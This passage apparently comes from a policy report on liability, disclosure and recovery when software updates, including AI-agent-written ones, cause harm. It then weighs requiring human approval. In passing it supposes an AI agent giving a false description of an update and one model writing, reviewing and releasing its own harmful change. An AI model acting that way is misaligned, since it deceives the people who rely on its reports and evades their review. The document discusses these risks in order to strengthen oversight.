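Regulation 156 applies to vehicle software updates regardless of who wrote them. The manufacturer has to assess each update's effect on safety, so the regulation covers a harmful change made by an AI agent. But the manufacturer also records the update's purpose, and it could copy an agent's false description into that record without checking it. The regulation sets no deadline for telling drivers that an update they have already installed is harmful, although other vehicle safety laws may require a recall.

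In the United States, who is responsible depends mostly on the contract. BOD 26-04 binds agencies, but it binds contractors only if their contracts require it. It covers known flaws, so nobody has a deadline for removing a harmful change until someone identifies it.

The Cyber Resilience Act makes the product's maker, not the developer of the AI model, responsible for telling users. This leaves a gap when an AI agent harms an organisation that never bought anything from the agent's developer. In 2026, some of those organisations waited months to hear from the developers. California's SB 53, whose duties began in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state within 15 days, but it does not require them to tell the people affected.

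A new EU directive on product liability covers compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A maker can be liable, even if it was not negligent, when a defective update under its control injures someone or damages private property. It could not avoid paying for burst pipes by showing that an AI agent wrote the code. The homeowner would still have to show that the update caused the pipes to burst, although courts may presume some of this when the technical evidence is too complex.

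### Recovering from a harmful update

Once a company suspects an update, the order in which it acts matters:

1. It stops sending the update and suspends the account or AI agent that released it.
2. It identifies the affected machines and saves evidence from them.
3. It installs a safe version.
4. It replaces every key and password that the affected machines held.
5. It checks whether anyone used those keys to reach other systems.

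The company should save evidence before making the repair, because some of it exists only in a machine's memory and is lost when the power goes off. For the most urgent flaws, CISA tells agencies to collect this evidence and apply the repair within 24 hours, and to finish a report on what happened within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy. The company should create new keys on a machine it knows to be clean, or an intruder may steal those too.

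Returning to the previous version can bring back old problems. If the harmful thermostat update also closed a security hole, going back would reopen it. The maker would do better to release the old version with only the security fix added, but preparing and testing that takes time. Until it is ready, the maker could tell people to set the frost protection by hand or disconnect the thermostat from the internet.

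Some harm can't be repaired. A company can restore deleted data from a backup, but it can't undo an injury or make a stranger forget a medical record. Telling people promptly still helps, because they can turn off their water before the pipes freeze if their heating fails, or watch their bank accounts after a data leak.

### Should the law require human approval?

None of the rules above requires a person to approve an update specifically because an AI system wrote it. Some people want that requirement for critical systems such as power grids, trains and medical devices.

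The main argument for requiring human approval is that failures in these systems can injure people before anyone can withdraw the update. A human approver also prevents one AI model from writing, reviewing and releasing the same harmful change. If the law makes a named person responsible for each release, the company has a reason to give that person enough time and information to do the job.

Approval delays urgent repairs, but the delay matters little if the approver is on call, because a careful approval takes minutes or hours and the strictest deadline in BOD 26-04 is three days. It matters more for small makers with nobody available at night, especially when attacks begin soon after a repair comes out, as they did with PHP.

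A more serious problem is that approvers may not notice the harm. Most reviewers in the experiment described earlier missed the negative-number flaw even after a warning. If people who approve AI-written updates all day do no better, they could take the legal blame for changes they had no realistic way to check.

An AI-written update would also be hard to define. At a company where AI writes 90% of the code, the rule would cover nearly every update. Elsewhere, an employee could submit an agent's work under their own name. The rule would also miss harmful changes made by people, such as Volkswagen's cheating software, which its managers approved.

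The requirement would therefore be better based on what an update could damage than on who wrote it. A change to a train's brakes would need human approval whether a person or an AI agent had written it, while a change to the colours on its passenger screens would not. Regulators could test whether approvers pay attention by having companies occasionally put a harmless but obvious defect into a test release and count how often someone stops it. If approvers let most of these defects through, the company would need better automatic tests, smaller first releases or more time for each approval.
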